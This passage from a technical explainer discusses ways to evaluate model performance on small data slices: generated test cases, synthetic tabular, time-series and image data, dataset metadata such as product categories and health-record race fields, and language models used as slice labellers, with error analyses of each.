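These figures are inconsistent. In Indonesian, 47% of the votes confirmed the function, so if a case needed two votes out of three, at most 70 of the 100 cases could have passed, but the reported figure is 72%. The pass rate must rest on a looser standard for function than its definition suggests, and an evaluator who needs cases that test a particular function should rely on the lower figures.

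Generated cases match their intended slice much more often than their intended function. If the votes are right, between 87% and 95% of the cases belong to the slice, compared with nearly 100% for templates. At 87%, a true gap of 18 points between members and non-members would be measured as about 16, provided the membership mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's errors.

Wrong task labels do more damage. If 17% of the Indonesian labels are wrong, a classifier that answered every case correctly would score only 83%. OpenAI's o3 model had lower F1 scores for detecting hate on the generated cases than on the templates, by 7.5 points in Indonesian, 7.8 in Tagalog, 3.0 in Thai and 2.7 in Vietnamese. Label errors alone could produce drops of this size, though *SEAHateCheck* treats them as a sign that natural, colloquial text is harder. The two languages with the largest drops also have the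 least reliable labels, and the researchers had removed bad cases only from the templates. Four languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

### 3S Testing: extra members for small groups in a table

In a table, the evaluator can set the group directly. If a generated row is supposed to describe a Black woman over 75, the cells for race, sex and age contain those values. The other cells, such as income or blood pressure, are less certain to describe a plausible member of that group.

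3S Testing, the method of van Breugel and colleagues, uses generated rows to enlarge small groups:

1. The evaluator trains a generator on the whole real test set, including the task labels, so that it learns how the columns vary together. Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN, in which one neural network produces rows while another learns to tell them from real ones.
2. The evaluator fixes the columns that define the small group, and the generator fills in the rest as many times as needed.
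3. The tested model makes a prediction for each generated row, and the evaluator compares it with the generated task label.
4. To get an interval, the evaluator trains several generators from different random starting points and repeats the process with each. The estimate is the average of their results, plus or minus two standard deviations.

In the third step, the generator also supplies the answers treated as correct. The measured accuracy is therefore how often the tested model's answers match the generator's, which may misrepresent the group.

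The method can still beat a handful of real examples, because an estimate can be wrong in two ways:

average squared error = bias² + variance

An accuracy estimate from a small random sample of real group members is unbiased but has high variance. With 30 members and a true accuracy of 83%, the typical error is about 6.9 points. A generator may be biased, but it learns from the whole table, so its results depend less on which 30 people were sampled. If its bias is 4 points and its standard deviation is 3, its typical error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, which is lower than the error with 30 real members. With 300 real members, the typical error falls to 2.2 points, which is lower than the generator's. In this example, the two errors are equal at about 56 real members.

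Van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five medical and financial datasets. They trained the generator on only the small test set and checked the estimates against a large set of held-out real data. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with generated rows and 20.3 with the real test set alone. An error of 12 points is still too big to confirm most of the gaps an evaluator would look for. Intervals from 5 or 10 generators were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test data and contained the true value more often. Adding the real rows to the generated ones gave the most consistent benefit.

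### What a generator cannot add

The variance is lower because the generator also uses what it learns from the majority to model a small group. This works if, for example, age and blood pressure predict a disease in the same way for everyone. If a symptom means something different in the small group and the data include only a few of its members, the generator will probably reproduce the majority's pattern. The tested model may have made the same mistake, in which case its predictions will match the synthetic data and the results won't show the failure. Generating more rows doesn't help, because they add no new information about the group.

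Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, measured this limit by training generators on short simulations of molecules. With their best generator, 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation plus generated data gave estimates about as accurate as 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of simulation alone. Beyond a certain number of generated series, the error stopped falling, at a level that depended on the original data and the generator.

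A generator with little training data can also get the overall pattern wrong. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025), CTGAN reproduced the most important column fairly well after training on a large dataset, but the column's values shifted clearly when CTGAN was trained on only a small test set. 3S Testing uses the same generator and is intended for cases where test data is scarce.

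Checking generated examples against the generator's training data will not reveal these problems. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) studies generated examples of a rare class, such as patients with an uncommon disease. It proposes training the generator on half of the real data and finding each generated example's nearest neighbour in the other half. On clinical data in which the classes overlap, about 80% of the generated rare-class examples were closest to a real example of the common class. When the check used the generator's training data instead, the figure was close to zero.

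The 80% is not the share of wrong members, because a real rare case in overlapping data may also have a common case as its nearest neighbour. It would have to be compared with the same figure for real rare cases. But the difference between 80% and zero is good evidence that a generator's own training data cannot be used to establish whether its output belongs to a group.

Generated data are more reliable when the evaluator can supply information that the generator's training data lack. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on American cancer records, then gave it some characteristics of patients from a British dataset and had it fill in the rest. Averaged over seven prediction models, the resulting estimates of performance on British patients were off by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.258 for estimates from the American test set. The method corrects for differences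 in the mix of patients, but it works only if patients with the same known characteristics are otherwise alike in both countries.

### Synthetic intensive-care patients

In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to hourly measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. They used two American collections of intensive-care records, eICU (about 113,000 patients) and MIMIC-III (about 38,000). The models they tested predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days.

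The researchers divided patients into 32 groups by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. For each group, they set aside 80% of the real records as a reference and used the other 20% as the small test set an evaluator might have. They then generated as many synthetic records as there were in the reference, and compared the model's AUC on the small test set and on the synthetic records with its AUC on the reference. The errors below are differences in AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

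| | Error with small real test set | Error with generated patients | Groups where generated patients were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

These results come from the best generator, which the researchers had adapted for testing and tuned separately for each dataset and task. The version without their changes also had a lower average error than the small real sets, but on eICU it was better in fewer than half of the groups. It reduced the error a lot in some groups and increased it slightly in many others, and an evaluator without a reference could not tell which groups had improved.

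A more serious problem with the comparison is that the generator's training data included the reference records, so the generated patients drew on the full group while the small test set contained a fifth of it. An evaluator who held all those records would test the model on them directly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone with only the small set could get the same accuracy from a generator. It does support another use, in which a hospital that cannot share its records gives outsiders a generated version for testing.

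### Synthetic chest scans

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, did something similar with chest CT scans. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 62,829 cross-sectional images, each paired with a short text giving the patient's age group, sex and whether the scan showed COVID-19. They could then request, for instance, a COVID-19 scan of a woman under 20.

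The researchers used other classifiers to check whether the images matched these requests. The diagnosis was almost always recognisable, and the sex matched in about 85% of images. But the age group matched in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the age classifier, since age is hard to judge from a single image. Even so, the researchers had little evidence that the images in an "under 20s" slice resembled scans of people under 20.

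A COVID-19 classifier scored almost the same overall on real images as on an equal number of generated ones, according to three common measures.

| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9996 | 0.9985 |
| Recall | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.984 | 0.949 |

Recall and precision here describe how well the classifier detects COVID-19. The Matthews correlation, which changed the most, measures how closely the classifier's answers match the true diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The 0.9-point fall in accuracy means that the error rate more than tripled, from 0.4% to 1.3%.

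Within groups defined by age and sex, generated images gave more accurate estimates than real ones only when the evaluator had few real images. The researchers compared a small real test set and a large generated one with a real reference set of 71,037 images. In groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the Matthews correlation was off by 0.081 on average with generated images and by 0.183 with real ones. In groups with 1,500 or more, the error was 0.178 with generated images and 0.070 with real ones.

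The small test set had about 90 images per patient, so the 1,500-image threshold corresponds to roughly 17 patients. The researchers warn that this threshold is specific to their generator and should be measured again for any other. Ranking the groups by performance on the generated images gave the same order as the reference (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the small real set matched it only roughly (0.61). Only seven groups had enough data for that comparison.

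As in the intensive-care study, the generator had an advantage that an evaluator would lack. Its training images make up 72% of the pool from which the researchers drew both real test sets. It was trained on images from 644 patients, while the small test set had 187. The experiments with 3S Testing are the fairer test of whether generated members can replace missing ones, because the generator was not trained on the reference data.

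### Why standard confidence intervals are too narrow

An evaluator who generates 10,000 members and measures an accuracy of 83% would report a standard interval of about ±0.7 points. That interval describes how well the 10,000 cases pin down the model's accuracy on the generator's output. It leaves out how far the generator itself may be from the real group:

total variance = variance from fitting the generator + accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of generated cases

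Generating more cases reduces only the error that comes from having a finite number of them. If fitting the generator to a different sample of real people would typically change the result by 5 points, the uncertainty interval should be about ±10 points, however many cases the evaluator generates. That interval does not include any bias.

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) review this problem in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. They cite Decruyenaere and colleagues (2024), who found that analysing synthetic data as if they were real gave biased results with badly misleading confidence intervals. The same group developed corrections that brought the intervals close to their stated reliability. An older remedy from official statistics is to release several synthetic datasets and account for the differences between them in the interval, but this is valid only if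 the statistical model behind the data is right.

The ensemble in 3S Testing uses a similar idea, but all its generators learn from the same test set. If that set happens to contain 30 unusually healthy older patients, every generator will learn from them, and the results may be close to each other but wrong. Training each generator on a different resample of the real data would capture more of this sampling uncertainty.

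*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead uses the generator's past errors. If an evaluator has 40 earlier tasks with both a synthetic and a real result, the evaluator can use the differences between them to set the width of the next interval. This requires the new task to be like the old ones. Past tasks with plenty of real data are likely to concern large groups, and their errors may not predict the errors for a small group well.

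### When good overall fidelity hides a bad group

Evaluators usually judge a generator by how closely its output as a whole resembles the real data. A small group has little effect on that score, just as it has little effect on a classifier's average accuracy. For the chest scans, for example, the overall Matthews correlation changed by 0.035, while the average error within groups was two to five times as large.

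Bi and colleagues describe how different kinds of generator fail on small groups. Variational autoencoders, which compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them, can blend distinct groups together. Adversarial networks such as CTGAN can stop producing rare kinds of example while their overall scores remain good. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data step by step, are not guaranteed to cover rare groups either. Turning up the setting that makes their output follow the request more closely can also make members of a group too alike.

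That last fault appears in language models too. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) discusses survey answers from language models playing people with given characteristics. The average answer often matches that of real people, but too few answers fall at the extremes, so the answers for a varied group come out close to those of one typical member. Some of the researchers work for a company called Artificial Societies, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

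Such uniformity gives typical members of a test slice too much weight. This usually makes the tested model look better than it is, even if every generated member belongs to the group and has the right task label.

Bi and colleagues recommend checking, for each group separately, whether the generated members are plausible and whether they cover the full range of real members. This check requires real members that the generator has not seen. If a group has only 30 real members, an evaluator could train the generator on 15 and hold back the other 15, but an accuracy of 83% measured on 15 people has a confidence interval of about ±19 points.

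## Dataset metadata: tags and categories used as slices

Metadata lets an evaluator group real examples without anyone labelling, writing or generating them for the test. A shop files each product under a category so that buyers can find it, and every review of the product inherits that category. Users of a question-and-answer site tag their posts to make them searchable. Hospital staff record a patient's age, diagnosis and race for treatment, billing and official statistics. An evaluator who groups test examples by these fields relies on choices other people made for other purposes.

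Evaluators often use existing metadata to slice data. Yang and colleagues found 282 uses of slicing criteria in 20 popular ZenoHub projects. In 124 of these (44%), evaluators relied on existing annotations, most often the text's domain (65 uses), task (27) or language (20). Another 109 involved a simple computation, such as text length, 46 involved matching a pattern, and three needed machine learning to identify a topic. The 124 may include labels that benchmark builders added to help with analysis, so the share for metadata in the strict sense may be smaller.

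### When one product fits two categories

Running tights are both clothing and sports goods. If a shop allows only one category per product, whoever lists the tights has to choose. If they choose sports, every review of the tights carries the sports tag. An evaluator who selects reviews tagged clothing then gets none of them, even though they discuss fit and fabric like other clothing reviews.

Suppose an evaluator wants a slice of all clothing reviews, but 60 have the clothing tag and another 30, all for sportswear, have the sports tag. Selecting by the clothing tag gives a precision of 100% but a recall of 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. Adding the whole sports category would also bring in reviews of tents and dumbbells. If that category contains 300 reviews, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 90 ÷ 360, or 25%.

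*Amazon Reviews’23*, McAuley Lab's collection of 571.54 million reviews, has 33 named categories, including several pairs that cover similar products. "Books" has 29.5 million reviews and "Kindle Store" has 25.6 million. If nearly all the Kindle reviews are about e-books, a slice of book reviews taken from "Books" alone has a recall of about 54%. "All Beauty" has only 0.7 million reviews, while "Beauty and Personal Care" has 23.9 million. An evaluator who chose "All Beauty" for its name would get about 3% of the reviews in the two categories. Merging works well for these pairs because almost everything in both categories belongs in the slice.

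### Multiple, nested and missing tags

Some shops allow several tags per product, so the tights can appear under both clothing and sports. This restores recall, but precision falls if sellers add tags that barely apply. The two slices also share products, so the difference between their scores understates the difference in the model's performance on sportswear and other clothes.

Evaluators may have to simplify metadata tags before using them as slices. For one analysis, *Information Types in Product Reviews* (2025) started from products with several hierarchical categories, grouped related labels by hand into a few general ones and dropped products that had none. A different grouping would produce different slices from the same data.

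Nested categories, such as summer tyres within car tyres, cause labelling errors. In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 74,094 products that sellers on the Polish marketplace Allegro had listed in the wrong category. Sellers often listed specialised products, such as safety shoes, under more general or familiar headings like ankle boots. They also often listed products from neighbouring subcategories under the most typical one, so many all-season tyres ended up under summer tyres.

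Suppose a shop sells 600 summer tyres and 400 all-season tyres, and sellers list half of the all-season ones as summer tyres. The all-season slice then has perfect precision but only 50% recall, while the summer slice has perfect recall but a precision of 600 ÷ 800, or 75%. Using the parent category, car tyres, avoids both errors because it includes both types, but the evaluator can no longer test all-season tyres separately.

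In the AlleNoise dataset, 15% of the 502,310 products are in the wrong category. That figure depends on how many correctly listed products Rączkowska and colleagues combined with the wrongly listed ones, although they report that it reflects the true rate on the platform. They found the wrong listings through customer complaints and staff clean-ups, which probably miss mistakes that nobody minded. The errors are concentrated in a small number of categories, so the average is a poor guide to the error rate in any one slice. In a substantial share of categories, more than half of the products that belonged there were listed elsewhere.

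Missing tags lower recall and leave precision alone. In *Amazon Reviews’23*, 63.8 million reviews (11%) have the category "Unknown".

### Subject tags in language-model benchmarks

Tags can be inconsistent even when nobody has made a clear mistake. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models' knowledge, sorts its questions into 57 subjects, which users group into broader areas. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to assign questions from MMLU and from Swedish, Estonian and Danish exams to six such areas. The model's choice matched the reference category for 85.1% of 3,044 questions.

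Agreement varied widely by subject. It was at least 98% for Estonian biology, chemistry and physics, but 58% for Estonian geography, which the researchers had classed as a social science. MMLU's law subjects count as humanities, but GPT-5.2 put none of 15 law questions there and usually chose social sciences. Either choice is defensible, so an evaluator who compares models on "social sciences" should check where the law questions are. Their placement alone could help or hurt a model that is unusually good at law.

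Agreement was also low for catch-all subjects. For example, it was 28% for 29 questions that MMLU labels "miscellaneous". *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) excludes that subject because its questions have too little in common. Such a category isn't a usable slice because its questions share no property that could explain a low score.

Tags with similar names can also cover different material in different datasets. Thellmann and colleagues found no exact MMLU counterpart for any subject in the national exams. Estonian physics, for instance, corresponds to three MMLU subjects at different levels. If a model scores 80% on physics in one benchmark and 70% in another, the gap may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the language or country.

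### How well Amazon's categories match the reviews

Yang and colleagues used product categories as the correct answers for five slices of 6,000 Amazon reviews. A language model judged whether each review was related to the category. The table shows how closely the model's slices matched the product categories, first with the automatic setting that had the best average across all their datasets, then with a person helping to write the instructions.

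| Category | Share of reviews | F1, automatic | F1, with human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 61.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Movies | 7.0% | 59.1% | 81.1% |
| Home and kitchen | 6.3% | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| Electronics | 5.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Clothing | 5.4% | 72.8% | 79.1% |

The result for books is good partly because book reviews are common in the data. A method that put every review in the slice would have an F1 score of 76% for books and 12% for home and kitchen.

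The scores may be low because the categories overlap. A coffee machine with a timer could be in electronics or in home and kitchen, so the language model may correctly include reviews that have another tag. The scores may also be low because some reviews never name the product. In a sample review from *Amazon Reviews’23*, the customer calls the items "lightweight and soft but much too small", which could describe slippers. The only clue that they are beauty products is a remark about putting two together to make one "loc", a strand of hair.

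If categories overlap, the metadata slice is incomplete. But if the text leaves out the product, the slice is right, and the language model fails because it lacks information that the shop had.

Neither explanation alone seems to account for the low home and kitchen score. If the language model found every review with that tag and its F1 score was low only because it included others, its precision would be 32% and the slice would contain about 810 reviews from other categories. That is more than half of all the reviews outside books, movies and home and kitchen, far more than overlap between categories could plausibly explain. If the model included no reviews from other categories, its recall would be 32%, and about two thirds of home and kitchen reviews would have to be unrecognisable from their text. Both causes probably contribute, along with mistakes by the language model. For movies,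 human help raised the score by 22 points while the tags stayed the same, so much of the original disagreement with the tags came from the instructions.

Yang and colleagues report only F1 scores for these slices. Separate precision and recall figures would help to tell the causes apart, because overlap between categories lowers the language model's measured precision, while missing product names lower its recall. An evaluator could then check the disagreements against the product titles. If the model added a review to home and kitchen, for example, and the product is a kettle filed under electronics, the categories overlap. For reviews that the model left out, the evaluator could supply the title and ask the model again. If the answer changes, the review text lacked the necessary information.

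### Race and ethnicity in health records

Health records have fields for race and ethnicity that could serve as demographic slices. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) tested these fields in three Michigan health systems. They asked the parents of 4,333 children to choose from the same options as the medical record, then compared their answers with the record.

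The parents' choices matched the record exactly for only 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. One system offered 49 options for race, and if a parent ticked two, the record had to list both to count as a match. After the researchers put each child into one of five or six broad groups, 79% to 88% matched. The table treats the parents' answers as correct.

| | System A | System B | System C |
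|---|---|---|---|
| Black children: slice precision | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Black children: slice recall | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Hispanic children: slice precision | 93% | 94% | 68% |
| Hispanic children: slice recall | 81% | 79% | 33% |
| Race missing from record | 2% | 10% | 8% |

In all three systems, a slice of children recorded as Black would wrongly include few children but would miss up to 29% of those who belong in it. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. System C's precision for Hispanic children is low partly because some parents skipped the question, which left 13 of the 99 children recorded as Hispanic with no answer to compare with the record.

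The missing members of a slice are sometimes concentrated in one or two other categories. Of the 77 Black children not recorded as Black in system B, 60 were listed as "other" or had no race recorded. An evaluator could recover most of them by contacting only the families in those two categories, about 23% of the sample. In system A, by contrast, staff had recorded 33 of the 51 Middle Eastern or North African children as white. Those 33 children make up only about 3% of the white slice, but the Middle Eastern slice has a recall of just 16%.

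Metadata on mixed heritage has the same problem as metadata on running tights. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* compared survey responses with health records for 561 children in Kansas City. In the survey, 26.8% of the children had two or more races or ethnicities, compared with 11.6% in the records. The survey identified 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, all in combination with another group. The records listed six, so a slice built from them would have a recall of at most 14%.

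Staff do not always ask about a child's race or ethnicity. Freed and colleagues note that some may feel uncomfortable asking and enter their own judgement instead. A field that looks like self-report may therefore contain perceived attributes, with nothing to show which entries are which. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* compared records with parents' reports in an emergency department, and its results fit this account. The records were wrong for 56 of 206 children overall, but for 23 of the 29 whose race or ethnicity differed from their parent's. Staff may have looked at the parent and assumed that the child's race or ethnicity was the same.

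Records may be more accurate for patients who can answer for themselves. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found that the record differed from self-report on race for 13% of patients and on ethnicity for 6%, but the study included only 117 patients, most of them white.

### Performance gaps tied to unrecorded attributes

Even with perfect metadata, an evaluator can only slice by properties that someone chose to record. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied what this can hide by training a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and testing it on 22,281 images with unusually detailed metadata. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across slices based on recorded attributes such as age, race, body mass index and the direction of the X-ray.

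The researchers then used a version of Domino, the slice discovery algorithm, to sort the images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups.

The 61% figure is weaker evidence against metadata than it seems. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in that group, and the algorithm formed the groups partly from those predictions. The model's overall results imply that about 58% of its positive predictions were right, so any group with almost all positive predictions would have an accuracy near 60%, whatever kind of patient it contained.

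Comparisons within a recorded category are better evidence. The model was 87% accurate on both frontal and lateral (side-on) images, so slicing by view would have revealed no problem. But three of the discovered groups consisted mainly of lateral images, and its accuracy on them was 91%, 85% and 83%. The first two groups had similar recorded attributes, so the metadata did not explain the six-point gap between them.

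A discovered group can also point to an attribute missing from the dataset's metadata. For example, the researchers noticed many pacemakers in one group with 76% accuracy. Separate pacemaker annotations existed for only 200 of the test images. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on the annotated pacemaker images rose only slightly, from 70.0% to 73.2%.

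Bissoto and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the cause of the failures. They added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to X-rays so that the model would learn to associate both with disease. Slicing by one mark revealed a performance gap but missed the much larger gaps that appeared when the second mark was taken into account. This shows that an unrecorded attribute can hide a serious failure, but not how often this happens, because the researchers designed the marks to influence the model.

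### Where metadata is the best source

For some properties, recorded metadata is more reliable than any later judgement. A reader cannot tell which hospital took a scan or which account posted a review just by looking at the example, but the system that stored it usually records this information. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) uses several tests from the *WILDS* collection that group tissue images by hospital, satellite images by year and world region, and product reviews by customer.

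Dates are especially useful because they let an evaluator check whether a model performs worse on newer data. *Amazon Reviews’23* contains reviews from May 1996 to September 2023, each with its time of posting. An evaluator could compare the model's performance on reviews written before and after its training data ended, without interpreting the text to sort them.

Metadata also covers far more examples than annotators could read, and it keeps them in their original proportions. The Civil Comments workers labelled identities in only 450,000 comments, while *Amazon Reviews’23* has 66 million reviews under clothing, shoes and jewellery alone. Because the tags cover the whole collection, the evaluator knows that this category makes up 11.5% of it. The examples are real, so long complaints, spelling mistakes and sarcasm appear about as often as customers write them. But the reviews represent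 only the people who chose to write them, and old reviews may no longer resemble new ones.

Even a correct tag does not explain why a model scores low on a slice. If a model does worse on scans from one hospital, the cause could be the hospital's scanners, its patients or how its staff position them. The evaluator would need further attributes to find out which.

Slices can also become very small when each one contains a single person or site. In a *WILDS* test on Yelp reviews, 1,600 reviewers have 25 reviews each. The Amazon version has 75 reviews for each of 1,334 customers and judges a model by its accuracy for the customer at the tenth percentile, where only a tenth of customers get worse results. If a model had a true accuracy of 70% for everyone, its measured accuracy at the tenth percentile would, by chance alone, be about 60% with 25 reviews per person and 63% with 75. An evaluator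 can compare the measured result with these figures to see whether chance could explain it.

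## Language models as slice labellers, and how to correct their errors

An evaluator can use a language model to label which examples in a large dataset belong to a slice, even if nobody recorded the relevant property when the data were collected. The model reads every example and answers a question about it, as a human annotator would. Some of the labels are wrong, but the evaluator can correct the resulting performance figure with human labels for a small random sample of the examples.

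### From a phrase to a slice

Yang and colleagues built a tool called SemSlicer for this purpose. The evaluator supplies a dataset and a slicing criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool works in four steps:

1. It turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question. The standard template asks whether the text is related to the criterion. If the evaluator gives a longer description, GPT-4 Turbo can write the question instead.
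2. The evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo or both refine the question.
3. The tool picks eight varied examples from the dataset by sorting similar texts into groups and taking one from each. GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for all eight. For a rare group every answer may be "no", so GPT-4 Turbo can also write a few artificial members.
4. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller open model, receives the question and the answered examples, then answers yes or no for every text in the dataset. The texts with a "yes" form the slice.

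Yang and colleagues compared nine settings of the tool on 26 slices from four datasets. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score from 63.0% to 69.9%. Having GPT-4 Turbo label varied examples gave 71.6%, the best result without human help, while the artificial members lowered it to 68.9%. In the best setting overall, one of the researchers also described the slice and edited the question, and the average rose to 75.9%.

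The choice of question can affect a single slice more than these averages show. For HateCheck sentences about immigrants, a question written by GPT-4 Turbo gave an F1 score of 94.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the standard template gave 21.9%. Human help raised the score for comments about Jewish people from 69% to 86%, but lowered the score for comments about men from 30% to 11%. An evaluator should therefore read some of the output for each slice before relying on it.

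### Why the scores do not rank the sources

The 26 slices come from HateCheck's templates, AdaTest's hotel-review cases, Amazon's product categories and the crowd labels on Civil Comments. The F1 scores measure how well SemSlicer reproduced each set of labels.

| | Origin of the reference labels | Share of the data per slice | F1, best automatic setting | F1, best setting with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
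| HateCheck | Written for each group | 12% to 15% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| AdaTest | Written for each topic | 6% to 25% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Amazon | Metadata | 5% to 61% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| Civil Comments | Crowd workers | 0.5% to 3% | 56.8% | 59.2% |

Agreement with SemSlicer doesn't show that synthetic suites give the best slices and crowd workers the worst, because when SemSlicer and a reference label disagree, either could be wrong. The researchers audited 40 disagreements on Civil Comments and mostly sided with SemSlicer. The texts also differ in difficulty. HateCheck's short sentences usually name the group, while a news comment may refer to it once, indirectly, in a long argument about something else.

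The rarity of the groups in Civil Comments could alone explain the drop in F1 score from HateCheck. A labeller that finds 90% of a group's members and wrongly includes 2% of everything else has an F1 score of 88% if the group makes up 13% of the data, as in a typical HateCheck slice. If the group makes up 1.5%, the average for the Civil Comments slices, the same labeller scores 56%. Both scores are close to those in the table.

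### Finding weak slices and measuring their gaps

Yang and colleagues also tested whether imperfect slices still reveal where a model performs badly. For each dataset, they used Fisher's exact test to compare a classifier's accuracy on each slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset. When the reference labels defined the slices, accuracy was significantly lower on seven of the 26. The best automatic setting of SemSlicer flagged all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

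The table shows how far the classifier's accuracy on each slice fell below its average, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| | SemSlicer's F1 | Gap with reference labels | Gap with SemSlicer's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck: trans people | 95% | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| HateCheck: disabled people | 67% | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Civil Comments: women | 43% | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Civil Comments: gay people | 41% | 10.7 | 5.7 |
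| Civil Comments: Muslims | 73% | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Civil Comments: Black people | 69% | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Civil Comments: white people | 79% | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| HateCheck: gay people (false alarm) | 70% | −1.2 | 5.6 |

Slices this poor can still be used to detect a gap because wrongly included texts usually shrink the gap without removing it, and they also make the slice larger. Under the crowd labels, only about 30 of the 6,000 Civil Comments texts were in the slice for gay people. SemSlicer's slice was much larger, so a gap of 5.7 points was statistically significant.

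For comments about gay people, the gap measured with SemSlicer's labels was about half the size of the gap measured with the crowd labels, and for comments about white people it was a quarter larger. As a result, the largest gap was for comments about white people with SemSlicer's labels, but for comments about Black people with the crowd labels. Each slice was small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

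The false alarm probably arose because SemSlicer included sentences about trans people in the slice for gay people. The classifier was weak on sentences about trans people, so including them would make it look weak on gay people as well. If the slice had contained every HateCheck sentence about either group, its F1 score would have been about 70% and the classifier's accuracy on it about 63%. The actual figures were 69.7% and 63.8%.

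Seven out of seven is also a small sample. A method that catches only 60% of weak slices would still catch seven in a row about 3% of the time.

### When "gender" meant "power imbalance"

A labeller can follow the criterion perfectly and still return the wrong slice. To see how practitioners would use SemSlicer, Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who had found that the moral judgements of models such as GPT-4 matched those of Western, white, college-educated and younger annotators most closely. The researcher wanted to know which kinds of text caused this.

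They agreed on six criteria, including gender, age and religion. The slice for gender was full of texts that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher realised that the interesting texts were about unequal power between men and women, and suggested "power imbalance" as the criterion, with subsets for gender and age. The new slices took seven minutes to produce, and the researcher agreed with most of their contents. One text about a mother-in-law looked wrong at first but made sense on reflection.

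This is the clearest advantage of a model over crowd workers, who would have had to label the data again. It also creates a risk, because an evaluator who can redefine a slice in minutes can keep doing so until a gap appears. In the texts about age-related power imbalance, the model agreed best with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern absent from the full dataset. This slice was one of several examined after the first ones proved disappointing, so the finding needs to be tested on new data. The study also had only one participant, who came from the researchers' own network.

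### Newer models disagree about what belongs

GPT-4 Turbo and Flan-T5-XXL are several generations old. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two newer mid-sized open models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 12B. The task was semantic filtering, the database version of slice labelling, in which a model picks out the documents that satisfy a condition written in ordinary language. The researchers applied ten conditions to 254,369 records.

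On an easy condition, whether a game review is positive overall, the two models each selected about 43% of documents. But Gemma selected 47% of 489 contracts as containing a promise not to sue over or challenge intellectual property, and Qwen selected only 19%. Even if Gemma's slice included every contract in Qwen's, the F1 score between the two slices would be only 57%. For film scripts in which the protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information, Gemma selected 18% and Qwen 32%. There are no human labels to show which model was right, so an evaluator can conclude only that at least one of them labels these conditions poorly.

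The same study tested systems in which a small model labels the clear cases and a larger model labels the rest. The best of these, LOTUS, handled 83% of the documents on average without the larger model and still agreed with it on 97%. That agreement can be misleading for slicing, because even an empty slice has high accuracy when the group is rare. When Hou and colleagues varied how many documents satisfied the condition, accuracy stayed fairly stable for two of the systems, while F1 generally fell as matching documents became rarer. The small models were also overconfident, so a stated probability of 90% is not a safe substitute for checking the label.

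Comparisons with human annotators are more encouraging, though they involve slightly older models. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark passages that contained factual errors, translation errors or propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowd workers. Instructions had a large effect. Without detailed guidelines, the F1 score of Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Telling it to reason before answering cut the number of passages it marked from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, because it rejected many of them while reasoning.

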